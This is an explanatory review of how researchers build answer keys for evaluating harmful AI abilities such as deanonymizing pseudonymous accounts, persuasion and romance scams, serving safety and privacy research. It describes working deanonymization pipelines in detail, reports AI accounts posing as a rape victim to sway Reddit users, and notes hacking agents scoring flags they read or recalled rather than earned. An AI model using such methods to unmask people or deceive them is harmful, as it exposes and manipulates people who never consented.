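# Building Ground Truth for Evaluations of Harmful AI Capabilities That Have No Natural Labels

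## Why some harmful abilities come without an answer key

An evaluation of an AI system gives it tasks and compares its answers with those the evaluator treats as correct, which are called the ground truth. In arithmetic or school chemistry, the evaluator can look up the correct answers. For several abilities that matter to the study of misuse, such as identifying an anonymous writer, changing a person's political views or tricking a stranger into giving up their savings, there are often no answers to look up, so the evaluator has to build the ground truth before scoring.

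Suppose a researcher gives a language model the posts of 100 pseudonymous accounts and asks it who writes each one. The model names a person for 40 accounts and declines to answer for the rest. It gives a plausible argument for each name, such as a shared city, profession or unusual hobby. The model might be right about 36 of the 40, which would mean that pseudonyms gave those people little protection, or about only 4, which would mean that it mostly named the wrong people. The output could look the same either way, so without a list of the real owners, the researcher can't tell how many of the names are right.

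A natural label is a correct answer that already exists, so an evaluator can look it up instead of constructing it. Photographs often have one in the coordinates stored with the image. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs with known latitude and longitude, showed models only the picture, and measured the distance between the guess and the true location. Nobody had to judge whether a guess sounded convincing. Google's Gemini-3-Flash came within 1 km for 25.71% of the images and within 25 km for 58.48%. The evaluators still had to choose which images to include. They excluded famous landmarks, because recognising a landmark is a different and easier skill, and images whose coordinates were too imprecise.

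Hacking exercises have natural labels too. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the designer hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a contestant solves the exercise by submitting that string. A matching flag confirms the answer but doesn't show how the contestant found it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 exercises. Depending on the benchmark, only 62–87% of the recovered flags followed an attack that appeared in the record of the run. Some of the others were exposed where the model could read them, and a few came from memory of a published solution. When the researchers gave credit only for solutions backed by an observed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4–22.6% and the ranking of the models changed. Even so, a natural label establishes whether an answer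 is right, while the researcher with the 40 names has no label to check against.

### Three reasons for a missing label

Sometimes the answer exists but someone is concealing it, usually for good reason, as when a person writes under a pseudonym. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, faced this problem when they looked for test cases of deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a named person or to another account of the same person. They wrote that "the anonymity that motivates the problem also obstructs collecting ground truth data." Very few people link their accounts openly, and the research is about the people who don't.

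Comparing the same researchers' work with and without an answer key shows most clearly how much a hidden answer limits an evaluation. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits two old privacy scandals with AI agents, which are language models that can run programs or search the web over many steps. In one of the scandals, Netflix had released film ratings without names. The researchers pooled 1,000 raters, copied a few ratings from one rater's record, blurred the stars and dates, and asked the agent whose ratings these were. Because they had made the fragment themselves, they knew the answer and could report a success rate. Given only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for an older hand-built method and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5.

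The other scandal concerned search histories from AOL, for which nobody holds a list of names. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 histories, and in 10 cases they could corroborate the identity it proposed. They reported this count but not a 25% success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 40 people could have been identified from their searches, and a proposed name that the researchers failed to confirm may still have been right.

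When the true answer is concealed, human judgement can supply one, but this takes a lot of work. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can infer a writer's age, income, location and five other attributes from their comments. The labelled datasets the researchers found mostly covered gender and age, so they read 520 Reddit profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer and how certain they were, which took about 112 hours. The best model's first guess matched their labels about 85% of the time. That figure measures agreement with careful readers, so a wrong guess counts as correct if the same remark misled the readers, and a correct guess counts as an error if the readers missed the clue behind it.

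Persuasion poses a different difficulty. Say a man reads a chatbot's argument for a carbon tax and afterwards supports one. To know what the argument did, an evaluator needs to know what he would have believed that same afternoon had he not read it. Nobody is hiding this answer. It concerns something that did not happen, and the man himself cannot supply it. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Write Yₜ(u) for the outcome if person u receives a treatment and Y_c(u) for the outcome if the same person does not. The effect of the treatment on that person is

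Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u),

and one of the two terms is always missing. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme: we can see the child's test score after that year, and we will never see the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard one. With a light switch we can flick it on and off and assume that nothing else has changed. A person cannot unread an argument, and asking before and after does not help much, since opinions also drift for other reasons.

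An evaluator can estimate a message's average effect by randomly choosing who receives it, then comparing the average beliefs of the people who did and did not. This can show that a chatbot moved a group's average belief by five points on a hundred-point scale, but not which members' beliefs it changed. There is therefore no answer key for individual cases, and no amount of money or cooperation would produce one.

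Fraud poses a different problem, because whether someone would hand over their savings can be observed, but only by actually defrauding them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists ethical limits on "live-fire" trials, along with hidden ground truth, among the reasons malicious tasks are harder to study than benign ones. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals spend weeks winning someone's affection before steering them to a fake investment site. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, one a person and the other, unknown to them, a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers complied with the model's request in 46% of cases and with the human's in 18%. The study has exact labels for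 installing an app but none for sending money to a fraudster, which it could not have measured without taking its volunteers' money.

One ability can have more than one of these problems. To find out whether AI makes a scam more effective, an evaluator would need to measure real losses and estimate what the same victims would have lost to an ordinary scammer. The problems are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. If an answer is concealed, the evaluator can look for or construct cases in which they happen to know it. If the answer depends on what someone would otherwise have believed, the evaluator can only estimate it across many people. If observing the outcome would mean letting the harm happen, the evaluator has to observe something else.

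### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

In identification tests that have ground truth, the query is the profile the system has to identify, and the candidate pool is the set of profiles it searches for a match. In one test by Lermen and colleagues, each query was a profile from the professional network LinkedIn, and the pool held about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The system may name a candidate or abstain, meaning it gives no answer. Precision is the share of its answers that are correct. Recall is the share of queries with a match in the pool that the system identifies correctly.

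The table compares both versions of the invented 100-account case with real counts. For the real counts, Lermen and colleagues took 338 Hacker News users who had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the directly identifying details, and let an agent search the open web for each person. The pool of candidates was therefore in effect everyone with an online presence.

| | 100 accounts, 36 names right | 100 accounts, 4 names right | Hacker News users (Lermen and colleagues) |
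|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100 | 100 | 338 |
| Right | 36 | 4 | 226 |
| Wrong | 4 | 36 | 25 |
| Abstentions | 60 | 60 | 86 |
| Precision | 36/40 = 90% | 4/40 = 10% | 226/251 = 90% |
| Recall | 36/100 = 36% | 4/100 = 4% | 226/338 = 67% |

(The published outcomes for the Hacker News users add up to 337, one short of the total, which makes no difference to the percentages.)

The first and last columns have the same precision but very different recall because of abstention. An abstention never counts against precision, which measures only the answers given, but it counts against recall whenever there was a correct answer to give. Many systems attach a confidence to each guess and abstain below some threshold. Raising the threshold removes the less confident guesses. Ideally, it removes a larger share of the wrong guesses than of the right ones, so precision rises while recall falls.

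In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with the same users' comments in smaller film forums. Their method found 8.5% of the matches with the threshold set for 90% precision, and 2.8% at 99% precision. Across all 9,781 users, the latter would mean about 274 correct identifications, three wrong ones and no match for the other 9,500 or so. Whether that makes the attack weak depends on who is using it. A stalker looking for one particular person will usually find no match, but someone who wants to unmask any forum members they can will be able to rely on nearly all the names the method returns.

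All this assumes that a system's confidence is related to whether it is right, and sometimes it isn't. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) studies programs that guess who wrote a piece of code. It used abstention to test whether the programs' confidence was related to their accuracy, and on the most realistic student coursework it found no reliable level of confidence at which the guesses became usable.

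In a closed world, every query has a match in a fixed candidate pool. The same study made this assumption in its main experiments and described it as stronger than anything a teacher faces in practice. In the open world, a query may have no match and the pool is unbounded or unknown, so a system must also detect when the right answer is absent, as *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) notes for authorship. When matches are rare, wrong guesses can far outnumber correct ones even if the system guesses on only a few of every hundred unmatchable queries.

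### What evaluators use instead

Each substitute for a natural label leaves open whether the results would hold for the real harmful act. An evaluator can hide a link that someone has publicly disclosed between two of their profiles and ask the system to recover it, but people who disclose such links may write differently from people who conceal them. A synthetic split divides one person's record into two pretend accounts, which may resemble each other more than two real accounts would. A planted identity is one the evaluator invents and writes into the text, where the clues may be tidier than those a real person leaves. A proxy task is a harmless stand-in, such as installing an app, and the evaluator must argue separately that it supports conclusions about the harmful act. A simulated target is a language model playing the person to be persuaded or deceived, and *A Model of Multi-turn Human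 Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) cautions that such models may update their beliefs in ways people do not. Staged trials use real volunteers, but they know they are in a study and may act differently because of it.

### Why ethics shapes the choice

The most realistic tests of unmasking would expose people who chose to be anonymous, and those of persuasion or fraud would deceive people who never agreed to take part. Lermen and colleagues declined to run their method on any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit account, and they kept their code and data private. Their most realistic test used interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published in partly redacted form and that an earlier researcher had already attacked. Their agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and they judged 9 of the names correct. They add that nobody can fully verify this figure,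 which makes the answer key for this test weaker than those for their less realistic ones.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. In their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they explain that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. In one version of the experiment, a model inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past comments to personalise its replies. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human commenters.

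The users had not consented. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers responded that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. According to the forum's moderators, the university judged the risks minimal but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

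The Zurich experiment randomly assigned the type of AI reply each post received, so its comparison of personalised and generic replies is sound. But it did not randomly assign posts to AI or human replies, and the gap between 18% and 3% comes from that comparison. Despite its realistic setting, the experiment therefore cannot show how the posts that received AI replies would have fared with human ones.

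Gressel and colleagues took a middle course. Their volunteers agreed to a week of logged conversations in a study of how people form relationships online. An ethics board approved concealing that a partner was an AI, staff reviewed the chats twice a day, and everyone learned the truth at the end and could have their data deleted. The trade-off was a small group, recruited around one university, that expected to talk with strangers for research. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether models will run a marketplace scam in which the buyer pays in advance. It uses no human participants. Models play both the seller and the buyer, and no money moves. The test shows how far a model will go as the seller, but not whether a human buyer would have paid.

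## Hiding a link that people disclosed themselves

Some people who post under a pseudonym also publicly reveal who they are. For example, a programmer may comment on Hacker News under an invented username but link to her LinkedIn page in the account's public "about" field. She makes a convenient test case because an evaluator can look up the connection between her two profiles.

The evaluator collects many accounts like hers and records each LinkedIn page as the correct answer. A language model then deletes the disclosed link from the account, along with anything else that directly identifies the owner. The system under test receives what remains and has to find the owner's LinkedIn page. It is scored only on whether it returns the right page, not on its reasoning. The deletion step is needed only for the test because, as Lermen and colleagues point out, a real attacker would target accounts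 that were pseudonymous to begin with.

### What the redaction removes and keeps

The model has to delete enough that the test isn't trivial while still leaving something to find. Lermen and colleagues removed a detail if a web search for it would lead directly to the account's owner, and kept it if the search would lead to somebody else or to many people.

| Treatment | Details | What a search finds |
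|---|---|---|
| Remove | Names, personal websites and blogs, social media handles, usernames and projects on the code-sharing site GitHub | The owner |
| Make generic | Projects the person founded, training courses with a distinctive name | The founder or creator |
| Keep | Universities and other institutions, locations, age and gender, interests, technical skills | Too many people |
| Keep | Names of colleagues, local businesses | The colleague or the business |

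Under the second rule, the founder of a named programming community becomes someone who "founded a programming community".

The rules apply to each detail separately. A university stays in the text because thousands of people attended it, and a café stays because searching for it finds the café rather than the user. Together, though, a university, a café, a colleague's name and an unusual hobby may fit only one person. Lermen and colleagues wanted to keep such combinations because a genuinely anonymous user would reveal similar ones, and they were measuring the skill of piecing them together.

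### From an account to a name, and from a name to an account

In their open-web test on 338 Hacker News users, a model condensed each person's comments and submissions into a profile, then turned the profile into a redacted search brief for an agent with web search. The agent named 226 users correctly, which gives the 67% recall in the earlier table. The 90% precision in that table has a 95% confidence interval of 86–93%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

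This test has the most realistic search, but it yields only one combination of precision and recall, so it can't show how many people the agent would still find if it had to be right 99% of the time. It also relies on a commercial search engine that the researchers could not inspect, and that engine may account for some of the agent's success.

The second test runs in the opposite direction. The attacker knows a person's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts for ones belonging to the same people. Each person had at least one account in the pool, and for the few who had more, the researchers accepted any of them as correct.

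A language model first summarised the LinkedIn profiles and the accounts. The system then converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. For each LinkedIn profile, it retrieved the 100 closest accounts, and a cheap model chose one or declined to choose. If it chose one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compared the pair more carefully and gave a confidence score, which the researchers used to set the threshold for answering.

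For comparison, they adapted the method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. This classical baseline describes each person by a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. The similarity of two profiles a and b is

sim(a, b) = (sum of w_f over the attributes they share) / (sum of w_f over the attributes either one has), with w_f = 1 / log(1 + c_f),

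where c_f is the number of users who have attribute f. Rare attributes therefore count for more: one that 10 users have carries nearly four times the weight of one that 10,000 users have.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
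| Search, then GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the best method found about 445 of the 987 people and the baseline found one. The baseline did rank the right account first for 5.1% of the profiles, or about 50 people, but its scores gave little indication of which first choices were correct. Embedding search has a milder form of the same weakness, which is why its recall drops sharply between 90% and 99% precision. Much of GPT-5.2's improvement at high precision comes from better decisions about when to abstain.

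The 45.1% recall is uncertain. In their analysis of how recall changes with pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same pool size and precision. The difference may arise partly because 99% precision allows only four or five wrong answers alongside 445 correct ones, so one or two confident mistakes can shift the threshold substantially. Either figure is hundreds of times the baseline's recall. Both methods were also tested on the same people, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the recall figure for either one.

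### People who disclose and people who hide

Recall depends heavily on which people the evaluator finds. Lermen and colleagues also ran the web-search agent on two small sets of Reddit users. One was 25 people who posted in academic forums under usernames that revealed their real names. After redaction, the agent identified 13 of them (52%), named the wrong person for 5 and abstained on 7, so more than a quarter of its answers were wrong. The other was 36 people who had posted their own LinkedIn address in a software engineering forum to get comments on their résumés. The agent identified 9 of them (25%), named the wrong person for 1 and abstained on 26. The researchers suggest that, with direct identifiers removed, many of these users' posts contained only generic comments about software jobs. Because the sets are so small, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from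 about 14% to 41% in the résumé set and from 33% to 70% in the academic one.

Everyone in these sets had put their name on the account in some way, so they had little reason to be vague about their employer or city, unlike someone hiding from an employer. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited Hacker News profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts."

Older work on matching social media profiles gives some idea of the difference. In *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015) built two sets of account pairs known to belong to the same person. The first came from people who had listed their other profiles on Google+. For the second, they took email addresses from a spammer's mailing list and used several sites' "find your friends" features to find the accounts belonging to each address.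 The people in the second set had not advertised the connection, and only 69% of them had a profile photo on Twitter, compared with 96% of those who had listed their own links.

Goga and colleagues also prove a simple formula for a matcher that relies on one attribute:

recall = A × C,

where A is the probability that both of a person's profiles show the attribute, and C is the probability that the two values agree when they do. If A rises from 0.69 to 0.96 and C stays the same, recall goes up by about 40% without any improvement in the matcher. They conclude that datasets of self-listed links "do not preserve recall". Even the email set probably understates the problem, since most people in it weren't hiding. About 7% had Twitter and Facebook profiles that disagreed on every attribute the researchers compared, and Goga and colleagues suspect that these people were keeping separate personas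 on purpose. A guarded pseudonymous writer probably has more in common with that 7% than with the rest.

Kaushal (2020), in *User Identity Linkage*, found a similar gap between two groups who had both revealed a link. He compared 253,791 people who named their Instagram account in their Twitter biography with an equal number who had only shared an Instagram post on Twitter. The two usernames had nearly the same letters for about half of the first group and a little over a fifth of the second. When he trained a matching program on one group and tested it on the other, its precision and recall were 5–20% worse than when he used the same group for both. Lermen and colleagues deleted usernames, so this clue couldn't have helped them. But a person who uses the same name everywhere may well repeat the same stories and opinions, which no redaction rule removes.

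Disclosure may also change how a person writes. *Profile Update* (2023) followed Twitter users who added a social identity, such as their gender, to their profiles. They did not post more often afterwards, but more of their posts contained language specific to that identity. If adding a name to an account has a similar effect, deleting the name later leaves comments written by someone who was no longer trying to hide their identity.

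However, people sometimes reveal more when they feel anonymous, an effect that *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) calls "benign disinhibition". *Quantifying Intimacy in Language* (2020) found that Reddit accounts with "throwaway" or "anonymous" in their usernames asked substantially more intimate questions than other accounts in the same forums. Users of throwaway accounts can still give away enough for someone to re-identify them, as *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (2024) notes.

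However, intimate details often aren't identifying. A woman who asks whether it is normal to regret her marriage reveals something very private, but it is true of a great many people. Anyone could find her if she mentioned that she runs the only bakery in a named village, though that isn't private. The throwaway results show that hidden writers still disclose things about themselves, which is a reason to take the threat seriously. They don't show that hidden writers leave as many useful clues as people who link to their own LinkedIn pages, and hidden writers probably leave fewer. Recall measured on disclosed links therefore probably overstates recall on hidden writers, by an amount that nobody has measured.

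### Whether redaction can close the gap

Even careful redaction can fail to turn a disclosed profile into a guarded one. If the model misses a direct identifier, the agent can find the person through a clue that a careful target would never have left, and measured recall will be too high. If the model deletes a clue that a real target would have left, measured recall will be too low.

Both errors are common in redaction software. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 tools on synthetic texts about invented people whose characteristics followed US census data. An attacking model then tried to recover the details from the redacted texts. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other details to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people in the United States. This happened in 44% of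 cases when the text gave the details in their standard form and in 69% when it gave them in an unusual one. When the text only implied the details, most tools barely reduced the risk. The tool that reduced the risk most, from Microsoft's Azure, often did so by deleting too much. Redactors built on language models, the kind Lermen and colleagues used, balanced risk against deletion better and coped well with unusual forms, but some people could still be re-identified.

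In the Hacker News tests, a username spelled out in words or a half-quoted blog title could survive in the same way. But the rules can also make the test harder than a real attack, because they delete or blur details that real pseudonymous users sometimes reveal, such as a link to an old blog or a boast about a project they founded. The open-web agent had a further handicap because it worked from a redacted summary, while an attacker could also search for the exact wording of a comment.

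An evaluator could measure at least the first error by reading the agent's record for every correct identification to see which clue was decisive, then withholding credit if the rules should have removed that clue. Milner and colleagues did something comparable for hacking exercises when they credited only flags that followed an observed attack.

Even perfect redaction would leave the larger difference in place. A guarded writer keeps her employer vague from the start, changes the age of her children, and uses another account for her hobby. Redaction can only remove things from a finished text, so it can't reconstruct what someone who disclosed the link would have written if she had been worried about being found.

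### Whether agreement between tests helps

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that each test has its own bias, but argue that their methods work "across a broad range of experimental setups" and so probably generalise beyond any one of them. Besides the disclosed links, they tested them on single Reddit histories split in two.

The reply is partly right. If language models had succeeded only on Hacker News, the cause might have been something peculiar to programmers, or the models might have memorized parts of the site, which was probably in their training data. But they also succeeded on film discussions and general Reddit histories, which makes such explanations less likely. This is good evidence that models can connect profiles from ordinary text, and can do so far better than the older methods.

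It is much weaker evidence about how often they would succeed against people who hide. Epidemiologists approach this problem through triangulation, which means answering one question with several methods that have different weaknesses. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) write in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* that agreement adds confidence when the methods' main biases are unrelated, and especially when those biases would push the result in opposite directions. They warn against applying several statistical techniques to the same data and treating similar answers as confirmation, because the techniques may all share the same error.

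The deanonymization tests use different data, but their main biases all raise measured recall. The people in the Hacker News and Reddit sets had revealed their own names, which makes them easier to find. The two halves of a single history resemble each other more than two separate accounts would, which makes them easier to match. Suppose the true recall against guarded accounts were 20%, and two tests measured it as 45% and 60%. Their average would be 52.5%, and a third test with the same upward bias would make the result look more reliable without bringing it any closer to 20%.

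A test biased in the opposite direction, or at least less biased, would be more useful than another of the same kind. For example, volunteers could tell researchers in confidence about accounts they keep secret. The closest test so far used redacted interviews with scientists. By the researchers' own judgement, the agent identified 9 of 33 people (27%), well below the 67% for Hacker News. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the size of the bias, because scientists describing their published research are also an unusual group and the answer key is less reliable.

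### What the method spares people, and what it costs other researchers

These tests are acceptable because they use people who had linked their own accounts publicly, though such people also make the tests too easy. When an agent reconnects a Hacker News account to the LinkedIn page its owner had linked to, it exposes nothing she hadn't already published. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study on disclosed links and split histories, along with the attack on the interviews.

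A successful match reveals nothing new only while the person's own link stays public. Someone may delete the link later because she has changed jobs or is being stalked, and a published dataset would preserve the connection she tried to withdraw. Lermen and colleagues say they withheld their data and code because the profiles belong to real people and working code would make it trivial to attack anonymous accounts. They also withheld the exact prompts and tool configuration for their web-search agent.

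Without access to the profiles, outsiders will find it harder to check or extend the results. They can't inspect the redacted profiles for leftover identifiers, which are the most obvious way the numbers could be wrong, and they can't trace the source of the difference between 45.1% and 33.0%. They also can't run a newer model on the same 987 people, so if another team reports higher recall, it will be hard to tell whether the models have improved or the people in the new sample were easier to identify.

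Another team could follow the published rules and collect its own disclosed links, but the services that supply them can shut down. *Sampling Labelled Profile Data for Identity* found that three services earlier researchers had used to gather such links were no longer operating. Google+, the source of Goga and colleagues' larger set, has since closed too. Krčo and colleagues were able to publish their texts, code and a public leaderboard because the people in the texts do not exist.

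## Splitting one person's record into two accounts

Lermen and colleagues found only 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had connected them to a Hacker News account. A synthetic split treats two parts of one person's record as separate accounts, so it does not depend on people having connected their accounts themselves. One part becomes the query, and the other goes into a pool of candidates with parts of thousands of other people's records.

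The label is certain because both parts came from the same account. The evaluator can also include people who never disclosed their identity, which avoids the bias towards people who advertise it. But nobody tried to keep these two "accounts" apart. Lermen and colleagues call splits their strongest source of ground truth but accept that they are less realistic. How much realism is lost depends on where the evaluator splits the record.

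### Cutting by community

Lermen and colleagues' film test divided each person's posts from 2024 into two accounts. Posts in r/movies, the general forum, became the query, and posts in five smaller forums, such as r/horror and r/TrueFilm, became the candidate. A language model reduced each account to a list of film reviews with titles, dates and estimated ratings, and dropped everything else about the person. The two lists stand in for the accounts of someone who discusses similar things under two names on two sites.

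The overall recall of 8.5% at 90% precision hides a large spread.

| Films mentioned in both halves | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| Everyone | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The 1,359 people whose two accounts share five or more films make up 14% of the set but account for about 45% of the correct identifications at 90% precision. The method nearly always fails for the half of the set whose accounts share only one film.

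The table has no row for people whose two accounts have no film in common, because Lermen and colleagues removed them on the grounds that no method restricted to film preferences could match them. That is fair for comparing two methods on the same material, which was one purpose of the test, but it is a problem if someone reads 8.5% as the share of film commenters at risk. Applying the filter requires already knowing the correct match, so an attacker couldn't use it and would have to try everybody.

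Lermen and colleagues don't report how many people they removed. If they removed as many as they kept, and the method would have found none of those removed, the same method's recall over the whole group would be 4.25%, half the published figure.

### Cutting by time

The second Reddit test used people's comments on every subject. Lermen and colleagues split each person's history at the date that left the most comments in the smaller half. They then discarded everything within six months on either side of that date, leaving a one-year gap between the halves. Without the gap, both halves might discuss the same event, such as an election or a broken ankle. The earlier half is the query and the later half is the candidate.

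To qualify, an account needed at least three years between its first and last comment, at least 200 comments, with at least 100 in each half, and an average of no more than 24 a day, which excludes most bots. These rules give the system many comments to compare, but they also exclude throwaway accounts used for a weekend and then abandoned. Another 83 people were excluded because a model refused to summarise their comments, citing inappropriate content. They were too few to affect the results, though they may have had more reason than most to keep an account separate.

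The main test had 5,000 queries and 10,000 candidates. Half of the candidates each matched a query, and the other half belonged to people with no query. The researchers also prepared 5,000 queries with no match for a separate analysis. A language model turned each half of a person's record into a list of traits, such as a city, a profession and a few hobbies, with instructions to prefer traits that would still be true in a different year.

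| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical baseline, using shared forums | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search, then a model picks from the 15 closest | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, then a model ranks all the proposed matches | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the last step, a model compares proposed matches in pairs and picks the more plausible one each time. After 15 rounds, the attacker ranks all the matches and keeps only the top ones. This works well but needs a large batch of targets. A stalker looking for one person couldn't use it, so the row above is more relevant to that case.

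The same researchers ran the film test and the time test on Reddit data, with pools of nearly the same size. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% in the film test and 67.3% in the time test. The methods differ somewhat, but the obvious explanation is that the film test used only a handful of opinions about films, while the time test used at least a hundred comments on any topic. Neither figure represents language models' recall on Reddit in general.

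### Sampling a noisy fragment

An evaluator can also leave the record whole, copy a few entries from it, make them less exact, and ask which record they came from. This approach is older than language models. In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

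The researchers drew records at random and gave their program a few ratings and dates from each. The program scored every record in the dataset by how closely its ratings and dates matched those it was given, with more weight on rarely rated films. It named the top record only if that record's score beat the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the program again, it usually reported no match. The core idea, that several facts that identify nobody on their own can identify someone together, dates back at least 60 years, according to Narayanan and Shmatikov's retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*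 (2019).

In their 2008 paper, Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried a real second source, the public ratings on the film site IMDb. The site's terms limited them to a few dozen users. Two of these users matched a Netflix record with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up, while for nearly all the others the lead was no more than 2. Matches that strong are hard to explain as coincidence, but the researchers had no "oracle" to confirm them.

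The IMDb data was also messier than the fragments, in which the evaluator decides how large and how frequent the errors are. Many of the films weren't on Netflix, and some entries had a comment but no rating. Some people rated a film on both sites at the same time, but others did so whenever they had time, so the dates of their two ratings might have been unrelated.

Ko and colleagues repeated the fragment test with AI agents, using three separate pools of 1,000 subscribers and fragments of two, four, six or eight ratings. Half the time they moved the rating by one star, and they shifted each date by up to 21 days in either direction. The agents could run code but not search the web, and had only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The classical method needs a tolerance, which is the most days two dates can differ and still count as agreeing.

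| Ratings in the fragment | Classical, 14-day tolerance | Classical, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The comparison of GPT-5's 79.2% with the classical method's 56.0% slightly overstates GPT-5's advantage. Dates were shifted by up to 21 days, so the classical method's 14-day tolerance rejects about a third of the correct matches. Widening the tolerance to 21 days raises the classical method's score to 60.2% and reduces GPT-5's lead from 23 points to 19. That lead is still large, and well beyond GPT-5's variation of about 5 points between samples. With six or eight ratings, all the methods score close to the maximum and are hard to tell apart. Claude's 53.3% varied by 19 points between samples, so it is weak evidence.

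The 11-point gap between 79.2% and the 68% from 2008 doesn't measure how much the attack has improved, because the two tests differed in difficulty. Ko and colleagues' fragments were noisier, which makes the task harder, but their pool was about 480 times smaller, which makes it much easier. Their results do show that an agent with plain instructions can equal or beat a purpose-built program on this task.

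The evaluators also found that GPT-5 did better with two ratings because it made more use of weak tie-breakers, including how close the dates were. The dates were useful because the evaluators kept each one within three weeks of the true date. They would not help if an IMDb user rated ten years of films in one sitting.

### Shortcuts that the cut creates

A shortcut is a clue that gives away the right answer in a test but would be missing from the real task. The answer key is still correct, so the score doesn't reveal the problem.

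Suppose a woman in Portland posts about her city, her job and her bees, and opens a second account to write about her depression. If an evaluator splits the first account by time, Portland and the bees will probably appear in both halves, whereas if she is careful, neither will appear in the second account. Forum membership matters a lot here because Lermen and colleagues told their filtering model to keep the first comment from any forum that reveals something about its users, and gave forums for cities, illnesses, professions and niche hobbies as examples.

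When someone abandons one account and starts another under a new name, shared forums are a genuine clue, because people keep their hobbies. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the time split resembles both this case and that of someone who keeps a secret account alongside a main one. It fits the abandoned account much better, because a main account and a secret one are typically active at the same time and differ in topic, whereas the two halves of a time split cover similar topics at different times. The similar topics make the halves easier to match than a main and a secret account, but the gap in time removes other clues, such as two accounts mentioning the same storm, which might happen if both were in use that week.

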